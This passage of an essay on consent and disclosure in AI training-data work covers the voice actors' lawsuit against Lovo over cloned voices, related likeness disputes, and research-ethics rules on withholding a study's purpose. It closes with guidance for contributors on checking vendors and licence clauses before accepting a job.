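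The actors learned of this by chance on 11 July 2023, when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating an episode of a podcast called *Deadline Strike Talk*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Friends and colleagues also recognised his voice. The actors then searched Lovo's website and videos, where they found the voices Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. More than three years had passed since Lehrman's job, and the actors might not have found out if the producers had picked another voice. Their complaint also pointed to soundalikes of famous people on the site, with names such as "Barack Yo Mama" (Brittain, 2024).

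When the actors' lawyers told Lovo to stop, in August 2023, the company replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings and had full permission to do so. It also said that sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices anyway. The actors say that both remained available. A year later, according to Law360, Lovo argued in court that the actors had not plausibly shown that the voices they heard were theirs and not computer-generated. The two positions are narrowly compatible, because a synthetic voice can be built from a real person's recordings, but Lovo had already conceded what mattered most to the actors, that it had used their recordings.

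Whether Lovo lied or later changed its mind depends on what it planned when it wrote the messages. The dates suggest that it lied, at least to Lehrman. A trade publication had announced the launch of Lovo's voice-over platform on 21 April 2020, so the company already had a commercial product when its employee told him, a few weeks later, that the research was academic. Lovo was also showing Sage's clone to investors within months of her job. Lovo may instead have wanted the recordings for experiments and decided only later to sell the results, which would make this a change of use that broke a promise. Neither actor had agreed to that. Lehrman says he would have refused the work had he known, and Fiverr charged buyers extra for commercial and broadcast rights, so the price would also have been higher.

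### Which claims survived

Lovo asked the court to dismiss the entire complaint, which contained 16 claims, several of them overlapping. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, could plausibly make the defendant liable, so the actors had not won the claims that survived.

| Claim | Ruling, July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | The Fiverr messages could amount to a written contract that limited use |
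| New York Civil Rights Law (right of publicity) | Proceeds | The law protects a person's voice, and a recognisable clone can count as that voice |
| New York consumer-protection law | Proceeds in part | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright: Sage's own recording in promotions | Proceeds | Lovo used the actual recording for marketing, outside its licence |
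| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain how training copies a recording |
| Copyright: the clones' speech, and customers' use of it | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of it |
| Federal trademark and false-advertising law | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product and not a brand; a false claim about licences falls outside the law |
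| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim, and the actors showed no loss of the kind that New York compensates |
| Conversion, unjust enrichment, unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

The contract claim depended on the chat messages. New York requires a signed, written contract for any agreement that cannot be completed within a year, and a promise never to use a recording for something else has no end date. Lovo argued that pseudonymous chats did not meet this requirement. Oetken disagreed, since the messages stated what Lovo was buying, the price and the limits on use, and a screen name can serve as a signature if the sender means to be bound. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, by the Skadden lawyers Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, describes this as a broad view of how people form contracts today. A client therefore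 does not escape a promise to a contributor merely by making it anonymously.

The messages also narrowed what Lovo had bought. Fiverr's standard terms let the buyer of a voice-over use it forever and for any purpose except certain kinds of advertising. Lovo argued that this covered training a model. Oetken answered that the actors had plausibly replaced the standard licence with a stricter one, and that making test scripts for radio ads plainly does not include building a commercial AI system. With only the standard terms, the actors' objection to the training would have been much weaker. It was still unclear how the chats and the standard terms fit together. That may depend on which the actors agreed to first, and the complaint did not specify the order.

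New York's publicity law forbids anyone to use a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, regardless of any promise. Lovo pointed out that a 2021 amendment had added protection for digital replicas of the dead, and argued that the law must therefore exclude replicas of the living. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a living person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to add that protection. Using invented names did not help Lovo, since the voice itself identified the actors.

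The deadline to sue was a harder problem for the actors. The publicity law allows one year from first publication, and Lovo had been publicising the clones for longer than that. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Oetken thought this might happen whenever the software produced a new clip in an actor's voice. If other courts agree, people who discover a clone years later will still have a claim while someone is selling it.

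It is less clear how much that claim is worth, because the ruling does not settle whether it covers cloned voices sold as a product. The law professor Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, reads New York's law as reaching essentially only uses in advertising, and doubts that it covers such sales. On that reading, Lovo could owe the actors for its tutorials and promotional articles but not for the subscriptions it sold.

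The consumer-protection claim survived because of what Lovo had told its subscribers. It had assured them that they could use the voices commercially without restriction, but they could themselves be liable under New York's publicity law, so they had paid for something worth less than Lovo promised. Oetken held that the actors could not rely on what Lovo had told them, because they were not its customers. They could, however, sue as competitors who had lost work to a product that customers wrongly believed was safe to use. Labellers and chatbot raters would find it much harder to bring such a claim, since they don't usually sell anything to the client's customers.

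The actors claimed that their client committed fraud by lying about the purpose of the recordings, but the claim failed. New York limits fraud damages to out-of-pocket losses, which exclude lost future work and distress, and the actors had received the fees they agreed to. New York courts also treat an insincere promise as a breach of contract, not fraud, so a person who brings both claims must generally show a false statement about a present fact. Oetken read the assurances as promises about future use. Sage could have argued that "these are test scripts" described what the recordings were at that moment, but the complaint did not allege a false present fact. Anyone writing such a complaint now would probably separate statements like "we are a university laboratory" from promises like "we will not publish this".

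Copyright protects the sounds fixed in a recording but not the voice itself. Playing Sage's clip to investors could therefore infringe her rights, while generating new sentences in an imitation of her voice could not. Tushnet expects Lovo could have defended even playing the clip as fair use, because a company claiming to match a human voice has to play that voice for comparison. Training a model involves copying recordings, at least onto a computer, but the actors' complaint said only that Lovo "used" theirs to train its software. Oetken said they might easily fix this omission. He was less willing to stretch trademark law, which would have let established actors sue newcomers who happened to sound like them.

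Contributors whose voice or face is not recognisable in the product have far fewer legal options. Someone whose speech only helped a system to transcribe other people could not bring a publicity claim, because no listener could identify them. They would mostly have to rely on a contract claim, which requires a promise, and that promise usually comes from the vendor rather than the client. Lovo was an unusually simple case because the client did its own recruiting.

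*Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two companies asked federal judges to dismiss lawsuits by book narrators and others, who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. A narrator who recorded a book for a publisher has usually never dealt with the AI developer, and so has no message like Lehrman's to offer as evidence.

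### The bankruptcy

The actors filed a second amended complaint on 31 July 2025 with a fuller account of how training works. Lovo again moved to dismiss the training claim. According to MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025), it argued that the new complaint described AI models in general, and that neither those models nor the blog posts behind the account showed any copying of actual sounds. In November, Lovo called the actors' explanation a "word salad" in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Meanwhile the two sides continued to exchange evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, records 5 May 2026 as the last deadline for this, and a hearing on Lovo's motion was to follow on 16 June.

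The hearing did not take place. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that it filed for Chapter 7, the American procedure for winding up a business, on 27 May. The filing automatically halted lawsuits against the company, and Oetken stayed the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure presumably leaves out the lawsuit, in which the actors hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission. According to the Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*, the bankruptcy court listed it as a "no-asset" case, meaning creditors should expect little or nothing.

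Public reports up to early December 2026 do not show the lawsuit restarting. The halt also bars the actors from trying to take control of Lovo's property, and the cloned voices may well be part of it. If the trustee winding up the company sold its software, the buyer could acquire the cloned voice Kyle Snow, and the actors would have to object in the bankruptcy court. No court has decided whether Lovo's messages were lies. The written promises let the actors get further than any contributor in the labelling and transcription cases, but the actors may never collect any money.

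### Broad contracts and later technology

Lovo told the actors their recordings were for a narrow purpose and then went beyond it. In other disputes, the performer signed away broad rights, and the disagreement is over whether the contract covered a product the performer had not imagined. Greg Marston, a British voice actor, told the Financial Times in 2023 that he had found his voice on the website of Revoicer, a company that sells AI speech. Revoicer told him it had obtained the voice from IBM. Marston had recorded for IBM in 2005, for a satellite navigation system, under a contract that gave IBM perpetual rights to the recordings. IBM said it knew of his concern and was discussing it with him.

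Nothing public suggests that IBM told Marston anything false in 2005. Synthetic speech already existed, so he could have expected a machine to speak with his voice. He could hardly have set a fee that accounted for a stranger's customers typing any sentence they like and hearing him say it. IBM's argument is that a perpetual licence is supposed to cover uses neither party can foresee, and that the buyer pays for this. That is a reasonable reading of the contract, and under the definitions used here the case is a change of use that Marston had agreed to in general terms. It would look different if IBM had already planned to pass the voice on to others. Newer laws on digital replicas try to prevent such open-ended contracts.

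Bev Standing's case lies somewhere between Marston's and Lovo's. Standing, a Canadian voice actor, recorded thousands of sentences in 2018 for the Institute of Acoustics, a Chinese state research body, and understood that they were for translation. TikTok users later heard her voice reading their captions aloud. She sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in May 2021, and the app soon switched to another voice. She and ByteDance settled that September on undisclosed terms, so the public never learned how the recordings got from the institute to TikTok or whether the institute had a right to pass them on. If the institute told her "translation" while it was planning to supply an app, the statement was false. If the idea came later, the dispute is about whether her agreement covered that use.

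In May 2025 the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter said that "Iona", the announcer on ScotRail's trains, was an AI voice made from her recordings. She had made them in 2021 for the speech technology company ReadSpeaker and said she had understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. ReadSpeaker replied that its contract with Potter covered the use of her voice and that it had already addressed her concerns through her lawyer. Both statements could be true, because a contract may permit "text-to-speech products" even if the two sides only discussed helping people to read websites. Without seeing the contract or the messages, a reader cannot tell whether ReadSpeaker misled her or she mistook an example of how the recordings would be used for the only permitted use.

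What a performer can ask for depends partly on whether they received a specific promise about how their recordings would be used. Lehrman could point to a sentence that Lovo had broken. Someone in Marston's position has to argue that general wording should not cover a new technology. The Lovo ruling would give them little help, because it rested on specific promises that narrowed a general licence. A performer who received no such promise may still have a publicity claim in New York, unless the contract already amounts to written consent.

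### Faces and movements

Employees have faced a similar conflict between what a company says and what its form permits. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked more than 200 of its workers to film themselves talking to colleagues and making facial expressions for a project known internally as Skippy. The company told them that the videos would help its chatbot, Grok, understand faces and emotions, and that it would not use them to create digital versions of the workers. The consent form, however, gave xAI perpetual rights to use the data, including the workers' likenesses, for training, in its commercial products and in promoting those products. Some workers refused to take part.

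That same month xAI released animated companions that talk with users. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had told staff in April that it needed recordings of their faces and voices to make the companions more lifelike. The two reports differ on how clearly the workers knew about the companions. If all of them heard the fuller account, xAI disclosed its purpose, though it was a broad one. If some heard only about understanding expressions, they were told a half-truth, because the company was planning the companions at the time. Nobody has shown that a particular worker's face or voice was used in a companion. Either way, the workers had less freedom to refuse than Lehrman, who could have turned down $1,200 on Fiverr without risking his job.

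People who record movements for robots often know quite precisely what the recordings are for. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2025 that workers at Objectways, a data company in southern India, repeatedly folded towels with cameras strapped to their foreheads so that robots could learn the task. The work itself makes that purpose clear, but the workers are much less likely to know who will own the robots, or whether the same video of hands grasping and placing objects will later train machines for a warehouse or an army.

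Workers whose movements are recorded to train robots would get little help from the claims that survived against Lovo. Oetken explained that New York protects a person's identity, and that a picture can identify someone without showing their face if it shows enough other recognisable characteristics. Footage of a pair of hands from above will seldom show enough. A friend could recognise a cloned voice on a podcast, but not one worker's movements in a robot trained on thousands of people. A worker who wants to limit how a client uses the recorded movements will have to get that limit in writing before filming starts.

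## What research ethics allows when a purpose is withheld

Someone who reads sentences aloud for a university study may do the same work as someone who reads them for a vendor, but the university's researchers follow written rules about how much of the purpose they may hide. A case of misrepresented purpose strongly influenced those rules. Between 1932 and 1972, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study recruited 399 poor Black men with a false promise of free health care, then left them untreated to watch the disease develop. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdwork, credits the scandal with bringing formal research ethics to American universities.

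In 1974 Congress created a national commission to set out ethical principles for research on people, which it published in the Belmont Report in 1979. The Common Rule, a federal regulation based on the report, binds researchers whom US government agencies employ or fund. Committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) apply it. Members of the American Psychological Association (APA) follow its ethics code. Medical researchers in many countries take guidance from the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, and the 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

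### When researchers may hide a purpose

Researchers normally tell people what a study is for before asking them to join. Some studies would fail if they did. For example, people who know that a researcher is testing whether they copy others' answers will stop copying. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's online edition, allows incomplete disclosure in such cases on three conditions. The study must truly need the secrecy to reach its goals. The researcher must not hide any risk that is more than minimal. There must also be an adequate plan for debriefing people, when appropriate, and for sending them the results. Researchers should also distinguish disclosure that would ruin a study from disclosure that would only inconvenience them.

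The commission discussed withholding information but not lying, which universities have addressed in their own guidance. University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* defines deception as intentionally giving participants false or misleading information, and applies the same test of necessity to deception and to withholding information. This definition is narrower than misrepresented purpose, because a recruiter who presents a wrong guess as fact misleads contributors unintentionally.

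The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*), requires researchers to explain a study's purposes when they ask for consent. An institutional review board (IRB) can waive this requirement if the study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and will not harm participants' rights or welfare. If the study needs identifiable information, researchers must also show that anonymous information would not do. After any such study, researchers must give participants the missing facts "whenever appropriate".

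Researchers can avoid most of these steps if a study involves only adults and is brief and harmless, such as one in which participants solve puzzles or play an online game. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, describes this exemption as meant for research to which IRB review would add little protection. Under the exemption, researchers may mislead participants about the purpose only if the participants agreed to take part after being told that they would be unaware of it or misled about it. Researchers at Brown University can meet this condition by telling recruits that some parts of the study will remain unexplained until it ends. The recruits still do not know the purpose, but they know that the researchers are withholding part of it, and they can decline.

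Psychologists have more freedom to deceive participants. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) lets them do so without participants' advance agreement if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. According to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, its task force was still presenting a draft revision of the code in August 2026.

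The Declaration of Helsinki is stricter and requires medical researchers to tell participants the aims, methods, sources of funding and any conflicts of interest. It has no general exception for studies that need to hide their aim. Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers may ask people to consent to remaining uninformed about the purpose of some procedures until the study ends. If asking would distort the results, an ethics committee must explicitly approve withholding the purpose without asking.

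### What they may never hide

Under the Belmont principles, researchers may never conceal risks to get people to cooperate, and must always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. Standard 8.07 forbids psychologists to deceive people about a study likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Several rules go further and cover anything that would change a person's decision. The University of Arizona's *Deception Research* (2022) tells researchers not to deceive people about any aspect of a study that would affect their willingness to participate, and the CIOMS guidelines prohibit active deception that hides something a reasonable person would refuse to accept. An IRB that alters a consent form under the Common Rule must likewise keep the information that a reasonable person would want when deciding. Yet the same conditions allow an IRB to waive consent entirely,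 which removes this protection.

Applied to data work, these rules would forbid hiding many of the uses that contributors object to. If someone would refuse to label images for a surveillance system, a researcher could not justify hiding that use by calling the study harmless. The rules offer much weaker protection against harm to other people. Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research, presumably so that they do not block studies over the studies' politics. An IRB could therefore approve a study whose results might improve weapons without considering that use. Participants would have to learn of it from the description of the study's purpose or by asking.

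The APA code, which Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce, requires psychologists to get consent before recording anyone's voice or image, except for some observation in public places. If the study depends on deception, they can record first, but must get consent during the debriefing to use the recording. Under this rule, Lovo could have deceived Sage about her "test scripts" only if it told her the truth and got her consent before using the recordings.

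### When debriefing is due

Standard 8.07 sets the firmest deadline. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let people withdraw their data. If researchers withheld information without warning participants, CIOMS asks them to reveal it before analysing the results and to let participants withdraw their data.

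The American rules are looser. The Belmont commission required a debriefing plan "when appropriate", and researchers who use the exemption for brief, harmless studies have no firm duty to debrief. Campbell University's *Guidance Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2019) asks them only to consider it. Some universities require more. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* expects researchers to debrief people as soon as feasible, unless the IRB approves a scientific reason for delay. They must explain the true purpose, what they withheld or misrepresented, and why. A vendor's message telling contributors "your data helped to improve AI" would meet none of these requirements.

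### Why experimental economists refuse to deceive

Experimental economists generally ban deception, and their main journals reject studies that use it. Their experiments usually pay people according to the choices they make, so the results are valid only if participants believe the stated rules. A person who suspects that the opponent in a bargaining game is a computer, or that the promised money will not arrive, is playing a different game from the one the researcher wants to study. Participants also return for other experiments and talk to each other, so deception in one laboratory can damage the results of laboratories that have never used it.

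In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants in one experiment and later invited people back for another. The deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. The researchers took this as qualified support for the ban on deception. Psychologists reply that some questions, such as whether bystanders help in an emergency, are almost impossible to study without deception, and that a good debriefing can repair much of the damage.

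The economists' ban applies to false statements. Economists seldom tell participants which hypothesis they are testing, and most do not count this silence as deception. The argument about trust also applies quite well to data work, because contributors work on several platforms and compare notes in forums. Some evidence suggests that distrust affects the data too. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept about 150 responses after removing spam. Nearly 80% of these respondents said they would answer a question untruthfully if they felt it violated their privacy. A vendor caught lying about one job can expect some of this caution from contributors on the next.

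### Subjects or members of the team

These rules can protect data contributors only if those contributors are research subjects. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction and then uses or analyses it, or whose identifiable private information the researcher handles. Contributors plainly interact with researchers and supply information, but it is less clear that the information is about them.

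Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish data about workers from data that merely comes from them. In one experiment, researchers paid some crowdworkers $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage and offered others a further $0.15 whenever a question fooled a model. These crowdworkers were human subjects because the researchers compared the two groups' questions to see how the set-up had changed people's work. In another study, people each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies. They were also human subjects, because the researchers analysed how deception varied with age and gender.

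Most labelling is different. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a task should be classified by its content, regardless of who does it. Researchers with small datasets often label the data themselves, so a crowdworker who does the same labelling must have the same status. Either both are subjects or both are members of the team. But a researcher who marks the verbs in a sentence is not experimenting on herself, since her labels help to build a tool and are not evidence about her. If supplying information for research were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd. Crowdworkers who label data are therefore members of the team rather than subjects.

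The symmetry argument works well for verbs, but a person who rates chatbot answers for RLHF is harder to classify because the data is a preference. Suppose the instructions ask her to choose the answer with fewer factual errors. Any careful person should make the same choice, a researcher at the client could do the rating instead, and the vendor will treat a disagreement as a mistake. Her rating is about the answers, so by that argument she is part of the research team.

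If the instructions ask which answer she would rather receive, the reward model will learn from her taste, and she stands in for the client's users much as someone at a tasting stands in for shoppers. Replacing her with one of the client's engineers could change the result, which weakens the symmetry. The Common Rule treats tasters in food studies as human subjects, although it exempts those studies from most requirements. Shmueli and colleagues quote guidance from the University of Washington that asking workers what they think about something usually yields information about the workers. Kaushik and colleagues could answer that the client analyses the chatbot and has no interest in the rater as a person. That reply is fair as long as it remains true, but once the client compares ratings by country, or measures how often a persuasive wrong answer fools people, it is studying the raters,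 perhaps using choices they made months earlier for another reason.

Kaushik and colleagues found a loophole. One team can collect data from crowdworkers, analyse only its subject matter and publish it all without names. Another team can then use that data to study the workers. It's possible that neither project would need review, although a single project doing both would. Researchers have used published datasets in this way, training models to predict which crowdworker wrote a given text. Kaushik and colleagues want the Common Rule to cover researchers who release such data, and want IRBs to review related studies together. They oppose treating every crowdworker as a research subject, and would protect the rest through employment and workplace law.

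Counting contributors as part of the research team does not make secrecy easier to justify. They lose a subject's right to an explanation, but a research assistant in a university laboratory would usually know what the project was for and who was paying for it.

### Risks beyond pay, and a study that never debriefed

Shmueli and colleagues are less confident that the line between "about" and "from" can be drawn. A worker who labels hate speech may reveal her politics, and one who writes a story from photographs may reveal her background. Researchers using Mechanical Turk can also see how long each task took. Shmueli and colleagues found that of 703 papers using crowdwork at three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned IRB review or exemption, while 122 mentioned payment. Many researchers seemed to believe that fair pay settled the ethical questions.

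Contributors who don't know the purpose of their work cannot easily judge its risks. A label on a political post reveals little about the labeller when it is used in a spam filter, but a good deal when it is used to study labellers' opinions. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for factual labelling, medium for ratings and subjective labels, and high for writing. Supposedly anonymous labels can also be traced to a person. Amazon gave each Mechanical Turk worker an identifier that matched their account elsewhere on its site, so a web search could lead to the worker's product reviews and name. Other risks come from the work itself. Annotators of broadcast news at one organisation had nightmares related to their work, and game-like targets may encourage compulsive work. Many workers live in poorer countries.

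In *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014), the security researchers Renkema-Padmos and Baum used a labelling task to study the people doing it. The researchers wanted to know whether a fake website looks more trustworthy if it tints the browser's address bar green. They posted a job called "Image Categorization" on CrowdFlower, the company that later supplied labels for Project Maven, and paid workers up to $0.20 for judging from a screenshot whether a site was safe. The job drew only 73 participants, so the researchers put a similar question to 3,001 people through Google's survey service. Some saw real login pages for Gmail or Bank of America, and others saw fakes with addresses such as "bankofarnerica.com", where "rn" imitates "m". After a correction for bots, about a third of the Google participants who saw a fake called it secure. The green tint made no clear difference.

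The researchers acknowledged that they did not obtain informed consent or debrief anyone, so participants never learned of the deception. They assumed that people on a crowdwork site implicitly consent to harmless tasks. They blamed the lack of debriefing largely on the platforms' technical limits, and thought few people would have read an explanation. They pointed out that CrowdFlower participants had rated the job at least four out of five for clarity and pay.

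We can learn little from those ratings, because the people who gave them did not know what they had taken part in. Agreeing to categorise images is also not the same as agreeing to have one's gullibility tested. The technical excuse is partly convincing for Google's service, which allowed no description and added about ten times the original price for a second question. On CrowdFlower, the researchers were already running their own code in the page, so they could probably have shown one more sentence after the answer. The study did little harm, but it left some people believing that a fraudulent bank page was safe. A debriefing would have corrected this without affecting the answers already collected.

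### Why commercial labs mostly fall outside

The Common Rule covers research that US agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so it applies mainly through federal funding. Nearly all American universities also apply it to their other research, but a company that funds its own data collection has usually not committed to following it. The rule also applies only to research, and Shmueli and colleagues read its requirement of generalizable knowledge as generally excluding work in industry. That exclusion is clearest for a lab that collects ratings to improve a product, and less clear for one that also publishes what it learned about raters. The rule also requires that contributors be human subjects, and many labellers are not.

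Government funding does not necessarily protect contributors. A US military agency paid Appen for Somali speech, and the Common Rule can apply to federally supported research abroad. If the project counted as research, the people speaking on the recorded calls might have been subjects, but someone who transcribed the calls would probably have counted as an extension of the research team. The regulation also excludes operational activities for defence and intelligence, and lets each agency decide which activities qualify.

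Two people can thus do identical tasks on the same site, one for a professor who needs an IRB's decision and the other for a company that doesn't. Shmueli and colleagues worry that requiring review of all crowdwork would widen this gap by slowing university researchers but not industry. The APA code covers some company research, since it still binds members in their professional work there, but most people who order training data are not psychologists.

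### Reasons for withholding a purpose, and the replies

Even where the research rules do not bind a client, they can help judge its reasons for secrecy. Commercial confidentiality is the most common reason and, by the standards of research ethics, one of the weakest, because it concerns the sponsor's interests and not the validity of the results. The Common Rule's one allowance for trade secrets applies to the consent form that researchers must post online for a federally supported clinical trial. An agency may let them remove confidential commercial information from the posted version, but this does not permit them to withhold it from participants.

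A client has a legitimate interest in hiding a launch from its rivals, but it can usually do so and still name a category of use. "A chatbot that answers health questions" reveals little when every large developer is building one. Epoch could have described FrontierMath's sponsor in similarly general terms. This is harder in narrow markets, where a description like "Somali telephone speech for an armed force" might identify the customer almost at once. Both the client's reason for secrecy and the contributors' reason to want to know are strongest in these cases. If the category has to stay hidden, the vendor can limit recruitment to people who have agreed to work for undisclosed military customers.

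The need for unbiased ratings is a better argument, because it resembles the one the Belmont commission accepted. Raters who know which answer comes from the client's new model may favour it, or punish it if they dislike the company. But to prevent this, the client only has to hide which model wrote which answer, and can still tell raters that their ratings will train a customer-service chatbot. Knowing the purpose may even help. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what would have made confusing questions easier to answer, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question and 34.9% chose the platform that would use the answers. The survey recorded workers' opinions and did not measure whether the extra information improved their labels.

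Clients might add that disclosing the purpose changes who takes the job. If everyone who objects to surveillance refuses a surveillance project, the remaining raters will be less representative of the public. This makes the data worse, but only because people are making the choice that consent is meant to protect. A client that hides the purpose to avoid those refusals is recruiting people by keeping them uninformed, which researchers may not do when the missing information concerns risks.

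Sometimes nobody can name the end use because the data will have many. A client may buy a thousand hours of speech with no fixed product in mind. The Common Rule addresses a similar situation with broad consent, which lets researchers store identifiable information and reuse it in later studies. They must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect what follows, and state what kinds of institutions may do it and for how long. Unless they plan to give participants details of each study, they must also say that participants will not get those details and might have refused some of the studies. A vendor could similarly describe its current plan and the other uses the contract permits. "Any AI research and development" would fail the reasonable-person test, because a person who films himself walking would not expect from those words that a system in a building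 will one day identify him by his gait.

Asking contributors to agree in advance that a purpose may be withheld works best when it is unusual. If every job on a platform carries the same warning, contributors learn nothing from it, and people who need the money will click through it. The Belmont commission thought an inducement acceptable to most people could become undue influence on someone especially vulnerable, and a refugee with no other income is in that position. A vendor that wants the agreement to be meaningful could offer comparable work with a disclosed purpose, so that contributors can refuse without losing a week's pay.

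Defenders of secrecy can also point out that workers in other industries often do not know where their products go. Someone who makes bolts rarely learns which machines they hold together. This is a fair objection to requiring a full account of every end use, and few people would want one for each task that pays a few cents. It does not excuse a false answer when a contributor asks. A vendor can easily meet the Belmont duty to answer direct questions truthfully, and "we do not know" or "we are not allowed to tell you" at least lets the contributor know that information is missing.

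Telling people the purpose afterwards is the easiest option for clients to accept, because much of their need for secrecy ends when a product launches. It helps contributors less, because a client that deletes a recording from its files cannot easily remove the recording's influence from a model already trained on it. A psychologist, by contrast, can usually delete a deceived participant's answers before analysing them. To have a real chance to withdraw, contributors need the explanation before training starts, when the client is most likely to want secrecy. An explanation after launch can still help them decide whether to work for the same vendor again.

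## Checking a job before accepting it

Few rules oblige a commercial client to explain what a job is for, so a contributor who cares about the purpose has to find it out. The best time is before accepting the job, when she can still decline it, ask for changes or charge more, and has usually not yet signed an NDA. The checks probably take an hour or two, which is worthwhile for a voice recording or a month of expert work but not for a single task that pays a few cents. Someone who does thousands of small tasks on one platform can check that platform once.

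### Who is offering the job

A contributor first needs the legal name of the company she would contract with. It tends to appear at the foot of the advert, in the opening definitions of the terms of use, or under a heading such as "Who we are" in the privacy notice. One Outlier advert for sound engineers gives the contracting company as Smart Ecosystem, Inc., as does the July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023). Searching for that name alone might have revealed little, but the owner can be identified from Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which lists Smart Ecosystem as an affiliate and Outlier as one of Scale's own sites. If a company's documents don't name its owner, public company registers often list its directors and sometimes its shareholders.

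Some corporate groups use one company to deal with contributors and another to deal with clients. Prolific, a site that recruits participants for research studies, does this. Under its *Specialized Participant Terms*, specialized participants contract with Prolific Research Technologies Ltd, while some researchers contract with a different Prolific company. This arrangement is legitimate, but a contributor who wants to be able to enforce a promise needs to get it from the company she contracts with.

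The next step is to find out who the vendor's customers are. Searching for the vendor's and its owner's names with words like "customer", "contract" and "government" will usually turn up press coverage and the vendor's own announcements. For Scale AI, noyb lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among the best-known customers, along with the US government. Such a list shows only who might have ordered a job, but it gives a contributor who would refuse military work a reason to ask Scale AI about military clients before she starts. She can conclude much less from finding nothing, since small vendors get little press and most clients prefer to stay anonymous.

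### What the licence allows

A contract's licence sets out what the company may do with the work, but some contracts transfer ownership instead. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, whatever a worker produced immediately belonged to the client, and Amazon could also keep it to improve its own machine-learning products. An owner can put the work to new uses without asking permission, so a contributor who gives up ownership can restrict later uses only through a separate promise from the new owner.

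Suppose a vendor offers $60 for reading 500 sentences aloud. In one version of this invented job, the contract contains a narrow clause:

> The Client may use the Recordings only to train and test software that turns speech into text, and only for captions on recorded video. It may do so for three years and must then delete the Recordings, but may keep software already trained on them. It may not imitate the Contributor's voice, alone or blended with others. It may not pass the Recordings to anyone else. Only a document signed by the Contributor can change these terms.

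In the other version the clause is broad:

> The Contributor grants the Company, its affiliates and its customers a perpetual, irrevocable, sublicensable licence to use the Recordings, and to create derivative works from them, for any purpose connected with artificial intelligence, including speech recognition. The Company may update these terms by posting a new version on its website.

The *permitted purpose* is the activity the company may carry out. In the narrow clause, this is training and testing software that turns speech into text, and the word "only" makes it a limit. In the broad clause, "including speech recognition" is just an example, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a description of the job. The *field of use* is the setting where the company may carry out the activity. Without the words about recorded video, the client could use the same software to transcribe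 employees' phone calls or intercepted conversations.

*Duration* matters less for AI than for advertising, because the effects of training remain in a model after the recordings are gone. The narrow clause makes this clear. A contributor who wants the client to retire the model too would have to ask for that, and few clients would agree. *Resale and sublicensing* determine who else can use the recordings. A sublicensable licence lets the company give others the same rights without asking the contributor, who may have no contract with them.

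A *derivative work* is something new made from the original, such as an edited clip or a labelled dataset. Lawyers have not settled whether a trained model is one, so a contributor who objects to *AI training* should make sure the contract mentions it by name. Leaving it out can be risky in a contract for ordinary voice-over or photography, since Lovo argued that Fiverr's standard terms covered training without mentioning it. A contract can also use less obvious words to permit a *synthetic replica*, a computer-generated copy of someone's voice or likeness. *Synthetic/AI Voices*, from the American voice actors' association NAVA, lists "simulation", "synthesization", "digital double" and "machine learning" as terms to look out for.

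A company with the *right to change the terms* can remove every other limit in the licence. If it can do this by updating a web page, the contributor should ask whether new terms apply to work she has already delivered. Courts do not always enforce such changes, but few contributors can afford to challenge them.

| Use of the recordings | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for recorded video | Allowed | Allowed |
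| Transcribing call-centre staff in order to score them | Not allowed | Allowed |
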